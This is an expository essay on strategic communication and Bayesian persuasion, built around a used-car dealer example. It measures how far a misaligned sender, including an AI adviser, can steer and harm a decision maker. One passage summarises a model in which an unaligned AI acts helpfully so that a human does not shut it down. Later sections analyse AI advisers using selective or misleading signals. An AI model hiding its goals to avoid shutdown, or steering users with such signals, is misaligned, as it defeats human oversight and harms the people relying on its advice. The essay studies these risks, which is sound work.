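# How a misaligned information source can steer a Bayesian decision maker, how much harm it can do, and when it can be detected

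## The setting: an informed sender and a decision maker who updates by Bayes' rule

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that studies situations in which one party has information, another must act on it, and the two want different things. The informed party might be a car dealer, a lobbyist, a rating agency or an AI adviser. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the field's founding model, in which a better-informed sender passes a message, possibly a vague one, to a receiver, whose action determines how well both fare.

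A misaligned source is a sender that would gain if the receiver acted against her own interest. The receiver in these models assigns probabilities to what she does not know, updates them by Bayes' rule when she gets new information, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. How much harm the sender can do depends on features of the set-up that are easy to confuse, and a small example helps to distinguish them.

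### One car, one dealer

A buyer is considering a dealer's used car. In this market, 30% of cars are good and 70% are bad. The dealer knows which kind this car is, but the buyer can't tell. Buying a good car is worth +1 to her, buying a bad one is worth −1, and walking away is worth 0.

The dealer is the sender, and the buyer is the decision maker (most papers say "receiver"). The quality of the car is the state, the unknown fact her best action depends on. Her prior, the probability she gives to "good" before the dealer speaks, is 0.30. What he tells her is the message, and her probability after hearing it is the posterior. With a posterior of *p*, buying brings her *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so she buys when *p* is at least one half.

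To get from prior to posterior she needs one more thing, the dealer's signalling policy: the rule that fixes how likely he is to send each message in each state. Say he recommends 90% of his good cars and 20% of his bad ones. When he recommends the car in front of her, Bayes' rule gives

P(good | recommended) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

Counting cars gives the same result. Out of 1,000 cars, 300 are good and the dealer recommends 270 of them; 700 are bad and he recommends 140. Of the 410 cars he recommends, 270 are good, so the buyer buys a recommended car. Of the 590 he does not recommend, only 30 are good, so without a recommendation her posterior drops to about 0.05 and she does not buy.

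How much a message changes the buyer's belief depends on the policy behind it. If the dealer recommended 60% of his bad cars, the same words would raise her probability that the car is good only to 270/690, or 0.39, and she would not buy. If he recommended every car, her probability would stay at 0.30. When the sender uses a message that its policy never produces, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the rule gives no answer, so theorists have to add an assumption about what the decision maker then believes.

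The dealer does not need to know everything about the car. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) point out in *Bayesian Persuasion* that one can define the state as the most informative finding the sender could obtain. Any remaining uncertainty is ordinary risk, which the sender cannot exploit.

The literature uses "private signal" in two senses. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), each sender receives a private signal before the game begins, meaning information that only that sender observes. Some models also give the decision maker private information. In Babichenko and Barman's *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2016), a marketer sends a private signal to each of many consumers, meaning a message that only that consumer sees. For example, a dealer who writes to ten buyers separately can praise a car to six of them and say nothing about it to the other four,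 and no buyer learns what the others heard. Kamenica and Gentzkow use "signal" alone for the whole signalling policy.

### Lies, omissions and true statements that mislead

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) separates what a sender says from what the listener comes to believe. Its definitions apply to messages with an accepted meaning, such as "the car is good" or "the car has never been in a crash". A message is a lie if the true state is outside that meaning and true if the state is inside it. A true message is the whole truth if it picks out the state exactly; otherwise, it is withholding.

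This definition of a lie does not depend on the speaker's purpose. The most widely accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, also requires that the speaker intend someone else to believe the statement. To defend omitting this requirement, Sobel cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The four stories that people most often classed as lies were those in which the speaker thought the statement false.

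Sobel defines deception by its effect on the listener's beliefs. A message is deceptive in a given state if the sender could have sent another message that would have left the listener closer to the truth. Formally, message *m* is deceptive if, for some available message *n* that leaves the true state possible, the belief after *m* is a mixture of the belief after *n* and a belief that assigns the true state probability zero, with positive weight on the latter. With two states, this means that the listener assigns the true state a lower probability after *m* than she would have after *n*.

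Some lies deceive nobody, and a sender can also deceive without lying. For example, a car dealer might call every good car "superb" and every bad car "good". He lies about each bad car, but a buyer who knows his habits can tell exactly which cars are good, so the buyer isn't deceived. Sobel calls exaggeration that listeners discount in this way "puffery".

Conversely, a true statement can deceive, depending on how the listener interprets it. Suppose 30% of cars are good, 20% have a worn gearbox, and 50% have crash damage. When a car has a worn gearbox, the dealer truthfully says that it has never been in a crash. A buyer who takes him literally rules out only the crashed cars, calculates a probability of 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 that the car is good, and buys a bad car. Psychologists call this technique paltering. Another buyer knows that this dealer calls his good cars "faultless" and mentions crashes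 only when the gearbox is worn, so she learns from the same statement that the gearbox is worn.

Silence works in a similar way. Suppose the buyer treats it as no news and keeps her belief at 0.30. If the car is good, silence is then deceptive in Sobel's sense, because the dealer could have moved her belief towards the truth. She also misses a purchase worth 1 as a result.

A decision maker who knows the sender's policy can still be deceived in a single case. The buyer updates correctly on the advice of the dealer who recommends 90% of good cars and 20% of bad ones. Yet when he recommends a bad car, she assigns a probability of only 0.34 to its being bad, whereas she would have assigned 0.95 if he had stayed quiet. She knows that he recommends one bad car in five, but not which ones.

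Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define deception by behaviour rather than beliefs, partly because it is contentious whether artificial agents have beliefs and intentions. On their definition, a sender has an incentive to deceive a target about some fact when two conditions hold in equilibrium, where each party does the best it can given what the other does. First, the sender's behaviour influences what the target does, but would not if the target could see the fact. Second, the target acts differently from how she would if she could see it.

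In the running example, an AI system is aligned or unaligned with equal probability, and a human decides whether to shut it down without seeing which it is. An unaligned system loses 1 by helping people, but it gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. So it helps, just as an aligned system would, and the human never shuts it down. If she could see its type, she would shut it down half the time.

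This definition covers falsehoods, omissions, and cases that Sobel's basic model leaves out because his sender always knows the state. A dealer who refuses to let a mechanic near the car, without knowing what the mechanic would find, may be deceiving the buyer by Ward and colleagues' definition. A system rewarded only for accuracy may also deceive, as a side effect, if it reports a diamond's location in coordinates that no human can interpret. Ward and colleagues grant that this breadth is both a strength and a weakness, since many philosophers would reserve the word "deception" for intentional acts. The broad definition seems better for a decision maker estimating how much she could lose, because the loss is the same whether or not anyone intended it. Ward and colleagues also prove that if the sender affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision, no sender policy is better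 for the target than a truthful one.

### Self-interested and hostile senders

Misaligned senders can be self-interested or hostile. A self-interested sender, the usual kind in economics, pursues its own aim regardless of the effect on the decision maker. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's opening example gets a payoff of 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. A dealer on commission likewise gains from a sale whether or not it benefits the buyer. A hostile sender tries to make the decision maker's payoff as low as possible.

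| Outcome | Buyer | Self-interested dealer | Hostile dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys a good car | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| She buys a bad car | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| She walks away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two dealers want different things when the car is good. The dealer on commission wants the buyer to have it, which is also what she wants, while the hostile dealer wants to talk her out of it.

Few real advisers are hostile in this sense, and the assumption mostly serves to guard against the worst case. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study an adviser who reports truthfully with a known alignment probability α and may otherwise send any message. They assume that the misaligned adviser minimises the decision maker's payoff because she cannot rule out any particular output from a misaligned AI system. They stress that they are not assuming malice, though they allow one literal reading, in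 which an enemy intercepts and alters messages between allies. For a given α, a rule that guarantees her some payoff against the hostile sender guarantees at least as much against every other kind. The rule may be more cautious than necessary, since a dealer who only wants to sell, for example, has no reason to disparage his good cars.

### What counts as harm

The no-advice payoff is what the buyer gets on average from the best action she can choose using only her prior. Buying without advice would bring her 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and walking away brings 0, so her no-advice payoff is 0. The full-information payoff is what she would get on average if she always knew the state before acting. She would buy only the 30% of cars that are good, for an average of 0.3. The difference between these two benchmarks, 0.3, is the most any adviser can be worth to her. The dealer who recommends 90% of good cars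 and 20% of bad ones brings her 0.27 − 0.14 = 0.13, so his advice is worth having, although it is worth less than half as much as full information.

The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example also starts with a prior of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if her belief reaches one half. She gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so her expected payoff is 0.7 without information and 1 with full information. The gap is again 0.3, and results about the judge also apply to the buyer.

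A payoff between 0 and 0.3 means the sender has withheld some value. A payoff below 0 means the buyer would have done better never to have met him. On average, this cannot happen if she knows his policy and updates correctly, because she can ignore him. Sobel calls a message damaging if another available message would have led the listener to a better action. He rejects the prior as a baseline, partly because a sender might then be unable to avoid deceiving. That is a good reason when judging the sender's conduct, but someone deciding whether to consult the sender at all needs the no-advice payoff. If the buyer has information of her own, say from a mechanic, the benchmark is the payoff she could get from that information alone, as in Dworczak and Smolin.

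### What holds the sender to its policy

So far the buyer has simply known the figures of 90% and 20%. Models differ in how she comes by them.

Under commitment, the sender announces a policy before learning the state and must then send messages according to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this a strong assumption and list settings that come close to it: US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, a school can fix a coarse grading scheme, and major medical journals consider only trials whose design the researchers registered before enrolling anyone. Babichenko and Barman add repeated dealings in which the audience can detect departures from the policy. A committed sender can still mislead. For example, a dealer can bind himself to recommending one bad car in five, in which case buyers know the rate at which he misleads them.

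Under cheap talk, nothing binds the dealer. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Once the dealer has seen that a car is bad, he can call it anything he likes. The buyer has to infer his policy from his incentives, and he chooses his words knowing that she will.

Other models fall in between. In a disclosure game, the sender may stay silent but faces a prohibitive penalty for making a false statement. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the adviser is in effect committed to the truth with probability α and otherwise free to send any message.

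The outcome also depends on what the decision maker knows about the sender's policy and whether she later sees the truth. She has to put a figure for that policy into Bayes' rule, and a buyer who puts in 20% when the truth is 80% will calculate correctly and still lose money. Someone who buys a bad car finds out within months, but someone who turns down a good one may never know, so a buyer can check a dealer's recommendations against experience far more easily than his warnings.

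The decision maker may or may not be able to bind herself in advance to a rule, such as buying no car without an independent inspection, however tempting the offer. Such a rule needs enforcing only if she would want to break it once the message had arrived. Dworczak and Smolin study an adviser who may be hostile and prove, under mild technical conditions, that some optimal rule is also her best response to each message she expects to receive, so she would not want to break it.

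## How far a sender can steer someone who knows its policy

A buyer who knows the policy the dealer follows can always ignore him, so on average his advice cannot leave her worse off. But he can still determine most of what she does and keep her from gaining anything from his information.

### Why free information cannot lower her expected payoff

Let a₀ be the action she would choose from her prior alone. When a message *m* arrives, she updates and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. She could still pick a₀, so for every message

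max over *a* of E[payoff of *a* | *m*] ≥ E[payoff of a₀ | *m*].

Multiplying both sides by the probability of *m* and summing over all messages makes the left side her expected payoff with advice. The right side becomes her no-advice payoff, because the payoff of a fixed action, averaged over all messages, equals its payoff under the prior. The advice has strictly positive value if some message she might receive makes another action strictly better than a₀.

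Suppose the buyer bought all 1,000 cars from the dealer who recommends 90% of good cars and 20% of bad ones. She would gain 270 − 140 = 130 on the cars he recommends and lose 560 − 30 = 530 on the others, for a total of −400. His advice doesn't change this total, but it divides the cars into two groups, so she can profit by buying only the ones he recommends.

The result is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Another is Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note he left unpublished. David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments generalises the result by showing that a more informative source is worth at least as much to every decision maker as a less informative one.

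The proof assumes that the information is free, that receiving it doesn't change the state or the payoffs, and that the decision maker puts the sender's true policy into Bayes' rule. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion false. A dealer who raises his price for anyone who asks his opinion breaks the second condition. Other people's reactions can break it too, which is why *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) claims only for teams with a common goal that sharing information harms nobody.

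The proof doesn't depend on the sender's motives, so it also covers a hostile sender. If the buyer knows a hostile dealer's policy, the dealer can at worst make his advice useless. Kazıklı and colleagues prove that when one side's gain is always the other's loss, a sender that must announce its policy does best by revealing nothing.

### The best policy for a dealer who only wants to sell

A self-interested dealer can do better than silence. The only thing that limits him is that the buyer's posteriors must average out to her prior. Under the 90%/20% policy, her posterior is 0.66 for 41% of cars and 0.05 for the other 59%, and the weighted average is 0.30. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this property Bayes plausibility and prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction. Take any set of posteriors, with frequencies that make them average to the prior, and some signalling policy produces them.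 To produce a posterior μ with overall frequency τ, the sender uses the corresponding message in each state with probability

μ(state) × τ / prior(state).

The dealer wants her posterior to reach 0.5 as often as possible. If it does so for a share *q* of his cars, those cars contribute at least *q*/2 to her average posterior. That average must equal her prior of 0.3, so *q* cannot exceed 0.6. To reach 0.6, her posterior must be exactly 0.5 whenever he recommends a car and exactly 0 whenever he doesn't. By the formula, he then recommends good cars with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 and bad cars with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

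Out of 1,000 cars, the dealer recommends all 300 good ones and 300 of the 700 bad ones. The buyer buys all 600 and earns 300 − 300 = 0, the same as if she had never met him. With full information, she would have earned an average of 0.3 for each of the 1,000 cars. An honest dealer would have sold 300 cars, so this policy doubles his sales.

She knows that half the recommended cars are bad, and she buys because refusing would be no better. In the model, she buys when she is indifferent, but the result barely depends on this assumption. If the dealer recommended 280 bad cars instead of 300, she would strictly prefer to buy, and he would still sell 580 while she earned 0.02 per car.

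The dealer can sell the 600 cars because he is candid about the other 400. Kamenica and Gentzkow likewise observe that a car salesman who tells some customers a car is wrong for them gains credibility with the rest. Under the dealer's best policy, every warning he gives is true, so a buyer should be slow to treat advice against a purchase as evidence that the adviser is on her side.

For more complicated cases, Kamenica and Gentzkow give a graphical solution. They plot the sender's expected payoff against the decision maker's posterior, then draw the concave envelope, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. For the dealer, the graph is at 0 for posteriors below one half and at 1 from one half up. The envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of one half, then stays flat. Its height at the prior is the most that the sender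 can get, which is 0.6 for a prior of 0.3. The method works because a policy splits the prior into several posteriors, so the sender's average payoff lies on a straight line between points of the graph (or on a flat surface, with more states), and the envelope consists of the highest such points.

The same method gives the buyer's loss relative to full information for any prior *p*. With full information, she would earn *p*. If *p* is below one half, the dealer sells a share 2*p* of his cars and she earns 0, so her loss is *p*. If *p* is above one half, she buys without being persuaded, so he tells her nothing. She then earns 2*p* − 1, and her loss is 1 − *p*. Her loss is thus the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, and it peaks at 0.5 when *p* is one half.

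In a wide range of problems, the decision maker is certain she is right when she takes the action the sender likes least, but is typically indifferent between her action and some alternative when she takes one the sender likes better. The dealer's influence is therefore fragile, because when the buyer's posterior is exactly one half, any further evidence is worth something to her. If an inspection caught one in ten of the bad cars he recommends and cleared every good one, she would earn 0.03 per car if his policy stayed the same, although a dealer who expected the inspection would adjust it.

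### Why more disagreement need not mean less information

A sender with a larger conflict of interest does not always reveal less. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist can commission a study for a politician who must choose a policy between 0 and 1. The state is the policy that would be best for society. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the state, with weight *w*, and a fixed target above 1, with weight 1 − *w*. He does best to commission a study that reveals everything if *w* is above one half, and no study if *w* is below one half. How extreme the fixed target is doesn't affect this choice, because it lowers his expected payoff by the same amount however much the study reveals.

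How far a sender can steer the decision maker depends on whether it wants her to respond to the facts. The lobbyist with a high *w* wants policy to track the state, but from a higher starting point, while the dealer wants a sale whatever the state. Kazıklı and colleagues find the same all-or-nothing pattern for a receiver who tries to identify the state, if the sender's expected payoff changes continuously with her belief. The dealer's payoff jumps when the buyer's belief reaches one half, which leaves room for a policy that reveals just enough to persuade her.

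### When nothing binds the sender

The dealer won't stick to the 3/7 policy if he can choose what to say after seeing the car. He can sell a bad car only by recommending it, so he recommends all 700 bad cars, and buyers learn nothing from his recommendation.

A cleverer code would not help the seller. If one message made the buyer more likely to buy than another, he would use it for every car. So in equilibrium every message he uses must lead to the same chance of a sale. If that chance were above zero, she would need a posterior of at least one half after every message. That is impossible because her posteriors average 0.3, so she never buys. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) reports the same outcome for the prosecutor and the judge, with the judge always acquitting under cheap talk.

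The buyer gets 0 with or without commitment, so in this example only the dealer benefits from it, by 0.6. Both would do better than without commitment if he could bind himself to honesty, since he would sell 300 cars and she would earn 0.3 per car. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows more generally that when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, a cheap-talk outcome is efficient only if the decision maker is certain to take the sender's favourite action.

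Lipnowski and Ravid published a similar graphical solution for senders of this type in 2020. It replaces the concave envelope with the quasiconcave envelope, the lowest curve on or above the graph that never dips and then rises again. The sender can no longer average between a good message and a bad one, because a sender free to choose its message would always send the good one. The dealer's step never dips, so it is its own quasiconcave envelope, and its height at 0.3 is 0.

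Cheap talk is more effective when the two sides partly agree. For example, a garage might advise a customer how much to spend on repairs, where the right amount is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. The customer wants to spend exactly the right amount, the garage would like her to spend £50 more, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. If she believed any figure the garage named, it would add £50 to the right amount, so precise figures cannot be credible.

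Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium here divides the possible states into intervals, and that the sender in effect reports only which interval the state is in. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, by Kono and Kandori (2021), replaces the original proof, which contained incorrect statements, but the theorem stands.) The customer then spends the midpoint of the reported interval. At each boundary between two intervals, the garage must be indifferent between the two reports, so its ideal figure there is halfway between the two midpoints. Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here £200.

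The finest division that fits has three intervals:

| Report | Right amount | What the customer spends |
|---|---|---|
| "Minor work" | £0 to £133 | £67 |
| "Moderate work" | £133 to £467 | £300 |
| "Major work" | £467 to £1,000 | £733 |

When the right amount is £133, the garage would like her to spend £183. It is indifferent between £67 and £300, which are equally far from that. The reports get vaguer towards the top of the range because the garage is tempted to exaggerate upwards, but they still remove 81% of the customer's expected squared error. With a bias of £250 or more, the range can't be divided into even two intervals, and the garage can convey nothing.

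There is also always an equilibrium in which the customer ignores the garage. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the sender learns the state. Under the same assumptions, they show that the receiver does better in that equilibrium as the two sides' preferences get closer.

Commitment would help the garage's customer, unlike the dealer's. Whatever the garage reveals, its expected loss is the square of its bias plus the customer's remaining expected squared error. It can't change the bias, but it can eliminate the error by telling her everything, so it would commit to full disclosure if it could. When deciding whether to help a source commit, a decision maker should therefore ask whether the source wants her to respond to the facts or to do the same thing regardless.

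### Is commitment a fair assumption?

Assuming commitment is most justified when the decision maker sees the evidence for herself, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of test drives and trial versions of software. A dealer who chooses the length and route of a test drive determines what it can reveal, but he cannot change what the driver notices. Kamenica and Gentzkow also argue that the assumption is useful where commitment is implausible, because a sender gains at least as much under commitment as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior. The concave envelope is therefore an upper bound on the expected payoff a sender can get through persuasion.

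Whether a sender without commitment can reach the ceiling depends on the policy it would choose. Kamenica and Lin prove that, outside knife-edge cases and with finitely many states and actions, commitment is valuable exactly when the sender's best policy needs randomisation. The 3/7 policy needs it because it treats identical bad cars differently. When the best policy is not random, it leads in each state to the action the sender likes best there, among all the actions the policy ever produces. Otherwise, the sender could improve the policy by occasionally swapping messages. The sender therefore has no reason to depart from the policy, even without commitment. With two actions and a large number of states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all possible pairs of preferences.

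Kamenica and Lin also consider a prosecutor who can commit but is legally barred from randomising. He would choose a fully revealing investigation, because convicting 30% of defendants is better for him than convicting none. By the same reasoning, a rule that identical cars must get the same advice would raise the buyer's payoff from 0 to 0.3.

But such a rule has a loophole, because cars are seldom exactly alike. The loophole also means that a dealer doesn't need commitment, as long as buyers can check that what he says is true. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) studies a sender that knows the state and must tell the truth but can leave things out. With only two kinds of car, this requirement protects the buyer completely. The dealer proves that his good cars are good, so she infers that any car he is vague about is bad, and she earns 0.3.

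Now suppose the bad cars have seven different faults, each affecting 10% of all cars. The dealer can truthfully say "This one has none of faults four to seven" about all the good cars and the cars with faults one, two and three. The buyer's posterior that such a car is good is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5, and she buys. The dealer has sold 60% of his cars without lying, randomising or committing to anything.

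| What holds the dealer to his words | Cars sold per 1,000 | Bad cars among them | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An announced policy | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| Statements must be true; one kind of bad car | 300 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Statements must be true; seven kinds of fault, dealer's best equilibrium | 600 | 300 | 0 |

Titova and Zhang show that when the decision maker has two actions and the state can vary finely enough, a sender with verifiable statements can in general do as well as one with commitment. This result concerns the sender's best equilibrium, but full disclosure is also an equilibrium. If the buyer takes every vague statement to describe the worst car that fits it, the dealer has to say which cars are good, and the buyer earns 0.3 again. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which interpretation of the dealer's statements becomes customary.

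In some cases, a sender can also get its full commitment payoff without announcing what it will investigate. In Arieli and Stewart (2026), *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, the sender privately runs tests, and the receiver doesn't know how many. The sender can disclose whichever results it likes but cannot forge any. If it can always run at least one test and its payoff depends only on what the receiver does, there is an equilibrium in which it gets its full commitment payoff.

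The same construction works in the car case. Say the dealer has time for one test on half his cars and two on the rest, and shows the buyer a pass if he gets one. He uses a test that passes every good car and 32% of bad ones. If the buyer took a pass at face value, her posterior that the car is good would be 0.57. But she knows that he may have tested the car twice and hidden a failure. With retests, a bad car gets at least one pass with probability 3/7, so her posterior is 0.5, and the outcome is the same as under commitment. Her suspicion is justified but doesn't help her, because the dealer has made the test strict enough to offset it.

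*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) reaches less favorable results for the sender. Its sender commits to one public experiment but may then run more in private and conceal the results. The motivating example is drug companies, which must register some trials in advance but can run others later. The paper cites a count of 4,209 trials that were legally required to report results, of which only about 41% did so within the one-year limit.

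In their example, the receiver chooses action 0, 2 or 3, switching from 0 to 2 when the probability of the good state reaches one third and from 2 to 3 when it reaches two thirds. The sender's payoff is the number of the action. If the public experiment leaves her belief at one half, the sender is tempted to investigate further and report only if the state is good, which would raise her action from 2 to 3. She anticipates this and treats silence as evidence of the bad state. If she is unsure enough about how many experiments the sender can run, its payoff falls short of the commitment level in every equilibrium. If she knows the number, the sender can avoid this loss by running that many uninformative experiments and disclosing them all to prove that it is hiding nothing.

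The used-car dealer faces no such temptation, because at a posterior of one half the buyer already does what he wants, and at 0 no further test could change her mind. His best policy therefore meets Dai and colleagues' condition as well as Arieli and Stewart's, though the two papers use different notions of equilibrium.

*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) shows that a sender that commits to payments instead of a disclosure policy can reach the same optimal payoff if it can randomise over the payments in private. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022) studies a sender that designs an experiment but is free to misreport the result. In that setting, the concave envelope is only an upper limit on the sender's payoff.

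Given this work, a decision maker can reasonably assume commitment when planning for a source that provides checkable evidence, even if the source has promised nothing. The assumption overstates how far a source that offers only words can steer the decision maker, unless that source has a reputation to protect. It also doesn't cover a dealer who announces a rate of 3/7 but secretly recommends more often. A buyer could discover this only from the dealer's record.

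### Many decisions at once

An adviser often answers many questions, and its answer to one may reveal something about another. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a human user could gain in this way from a misaligned AI system. The state is a string of *n* bits. The user guesses every bit and scores one point for each correct guess. The AI system sees the whole string, commits to a signalling policy that the user knows, and wants her to guess 1 as often as possible. For example, each bit could represent whether a used car is good (1) or not (0). The user wants to classify each car correctly, while the dealer wants her to call every car good.

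Bit *i* is 1 with prior probability *p*ᵢ. Without advice, the user guesses the likelier value of each bit, so her expected number of correct guesses is R₀, the sum over all bits of the larger of *p*ᵢ and 1 − *p*ᵢ. With full information, she would guess all *n* bits correctly. The value of full information is therefore *n* − R₀, the sum over all bits of the smaller of *p*ᵢ and 1 − *p*ᵢ.

Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the sender's policy is optimal for the sender, the user's expected score is at most (*n* + R₀)/2. The proof compares any policy with the honest one, under which the user scores *n* and the sender gets P, the expected number of bits that are 1.

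1. For a single bit, add the user's point for a correct guess to the sender's point for a guess of 1. If she guesses 1, the sum is 1 plus the true bit. If she guesses 0, it is no larger. So the two sides' expected scores can never add up to more than *n* + P, their total under honesty, and every point the sender gains beyond P costs the user at least one point relative to *n*.

2. The most the sender could hope for is M, the sum over bits of 2*p*ᵢ or 1, whichever is smaller. This is the 60% ceiling from the car case, applied to each bit separately. The gap between M and P equals *n* − R₀, the value of full information.

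3. The sender can always get at least halfway from P to M. It draws a decoy string at random from the prior and shows the user the true string and the decoy without revealing which is which. She considers both equally likely, so she is willing to guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. Bit *i* then gets a guess of 1 with probability 2*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ², which is never below the midpoint between *p*ᵢ and its ceiling. For a car with a prior of 0.3, the decoy secures 0.51, against a midpoint of 0.45.

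An optimal policy is at least as good for the sender as the decoy, so it gains the sender at least (*n* − R₀)/2 over honesty. The user's score falls below *n* by at least the same amount, to at most (*n* + R₀)/2. Guessing from the prior gets at least half the bits right, so her score without advice, R₀, is at least *n*/2. Her score with advice is therefore at most 3/2 times R₀.

The bound is an upper limit on the user's score, although the title refers to guarantees. Her only guaranteed minimum is R₀, which follows from the theorem that free information cannot hurt. Subtracting R₀ from the upper limit shows that she gains at most (*n* − R₀)/2. With full information she would have gained *n* − R₀, so she loses at least half its value, even if the sender picks whichever of its optimal policies suits her best.

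The sender can often deprive the user of any gain from its advice. If the bits are independent, it can apply the 3/7 trick to each bit separately and reach M exactly, and the user's score stays at R₀. For ten independent cars with a prior of 0.3, she classifies seven correctly on average with or without advice, although the general cap is 8.5. She gains little more if the bits are nearly independent. If the prior gives every string at least a fraction 1 − η of the probability it would have under independence, she gains at most η*n*. With ten cars and η = 0.1, that is at most one more correct answer on average.

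The user can gain more only if the bits are strongly correlated. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example with only six possible strings. The user expects 3.1 correct guesses from the prior and 3.9 with the sender's advice, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. One of the sender's messages pools the strings 100101 and 100110. After receiving it, she guesses 1 for both of the last two bits, but she also learns the first four with certainty, including two zeros that the sender would rather have hidden. With separate control over each bit, the sender could have obtained 5.8 guesses of 1. The correlations limit it to 5, and the user gains exactly the 0.8 that the sender loses. Her gain is still only 28% of the 2.9 correct guesses that full information would have added. The largest possible ratio is unknown but lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

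The loss of half the value is specific to a sender that wants the same answer whatever the truth. The garage that could commit is also misaligned, yet its customer would lose nothing. Yachbes and Tardos also assume that every bit has equal weight and that the sender sees the whole string. The result still supports a working rule for someone who relies on an adviser for many decisions. If the adviser always favours the same answer and the questions are largely unrelated, she should value its advice at close to zero, however many questions it answers.

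## When advice leaves the decision maker worse off than no advice

The no-harm theorem covers a decision maker who acts alone and updates by Bayes' rule using the sender's true policy. A buyer who is wrong about the policy can lose money by listening, even if every statement she hears is true. People who decide as a group can also lose money from listening, even if each of them is right about the policy.

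### Misplaced trust

Suppose the buyer believes that the dealer calls good cars "good" and bad cars "bad". She buys whatever he calls good and expects to earn 0.3 per car. If he in fact calls every car good, she buys them all and earns −0.4. If a hostile adviser instead inverts every report, she turns down the 30% of cars that are good, buys the 70% that are bad, and earns −0.7, the lowest possible payoff in this market.

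Her calculations are correct in both cases, but they describe a dealer who does not exist. Her loss depends on how far the imagined dealer is from the real one, and total variation distance is a convenient measure of that. Write P̂ for the joint distribution of states and messages that she believes in and P for the true one. Then

TV(P̂, P) = ½ × the sum of |P̂ − P| over all combinations of state and message.

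The distance, which runs from 0 to 1, is the smallest share of cases one would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

| State and message | What she believes | Dealer always says "good" | Adviser inverts every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good car, "good" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Good car, "bad" | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Bad car, "good" | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bad car, "bad" | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from her belief | | 0.7 | 1 |
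| Her average payoff | 0.3 (expected) | −0.4 | −0.7 |

A general bound on the decision maker's loss follows in two steps. Let R be the difference between her highest and lowest payoffs.

1. For each message, she picks the action that is best under P̂. The no-harm theorem holds in the world she imagines, so the payoff she expects is at least her no-advice payoff.

2. Now replace P̂ with P and let her go on acting as before. This shifts a share TV(P̂, P) of the probability from some combinations to others, and each unit of probability that moves costs her at most R.

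Her true payoff is therefore at least her no-advice payoff minus R × TV(P̂, P). The argument assumes that her prior is right, so her no-advice payoff is the same under both distributions. It also assumes that she updates without error, which real people often fail to do.

In the car market R is 2, so the bound allows losses of 1.4 from the dealer who always says "good" and 2 from the hostile adviser, while the actual losses are 0.4 and 0.7. The bound is loose for two reasons. First, a false report can change only what the buyer does, so we can replace R with *r*, the largest difference her choice can make in any single state, which is 1 here. Second, Step 1 ignores the gain *v* that she expects from the advice, which is 0.3. With both corrections, her loss compared with no advice is at most *r* × TV(P̂, P) − *v*. This gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the dealer and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the hostile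 adviser, which equal the actual losses.

When the buyer takes a source at face value, the distance in the tighter bound is the share of cases that the source misreports. A credulous buyer therefore does no worse than she would without advice as long as the dealer misreports at most 30% of all cars. The dealer who recommends 90% of good cars and 20% of bad ones misreports 17%, and she earns 0.13 from him, the same as a buyer who knows his rates. Suppose she believes those rates, but he now recommends more of his bad cars without her knowing, and still 90% of the good ones. She starts to lose money once he recommends more than about 39% of the bad cars, and at 80% she earns 0.27 − 0.56 = −0.29.

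Rare lies do little harm only when no single mistake causes a large loss. Suppose that one car in 1,000 has brakes that will fail, that a buyer loses 10,000 if she buys it, and that the dealer lies only about that car. His reports are 99.9% accurate, yet she loses about 9.7 per car on average by following them. An accuracy rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a source can do her unless she also knows how much she could lose when it is wrong.

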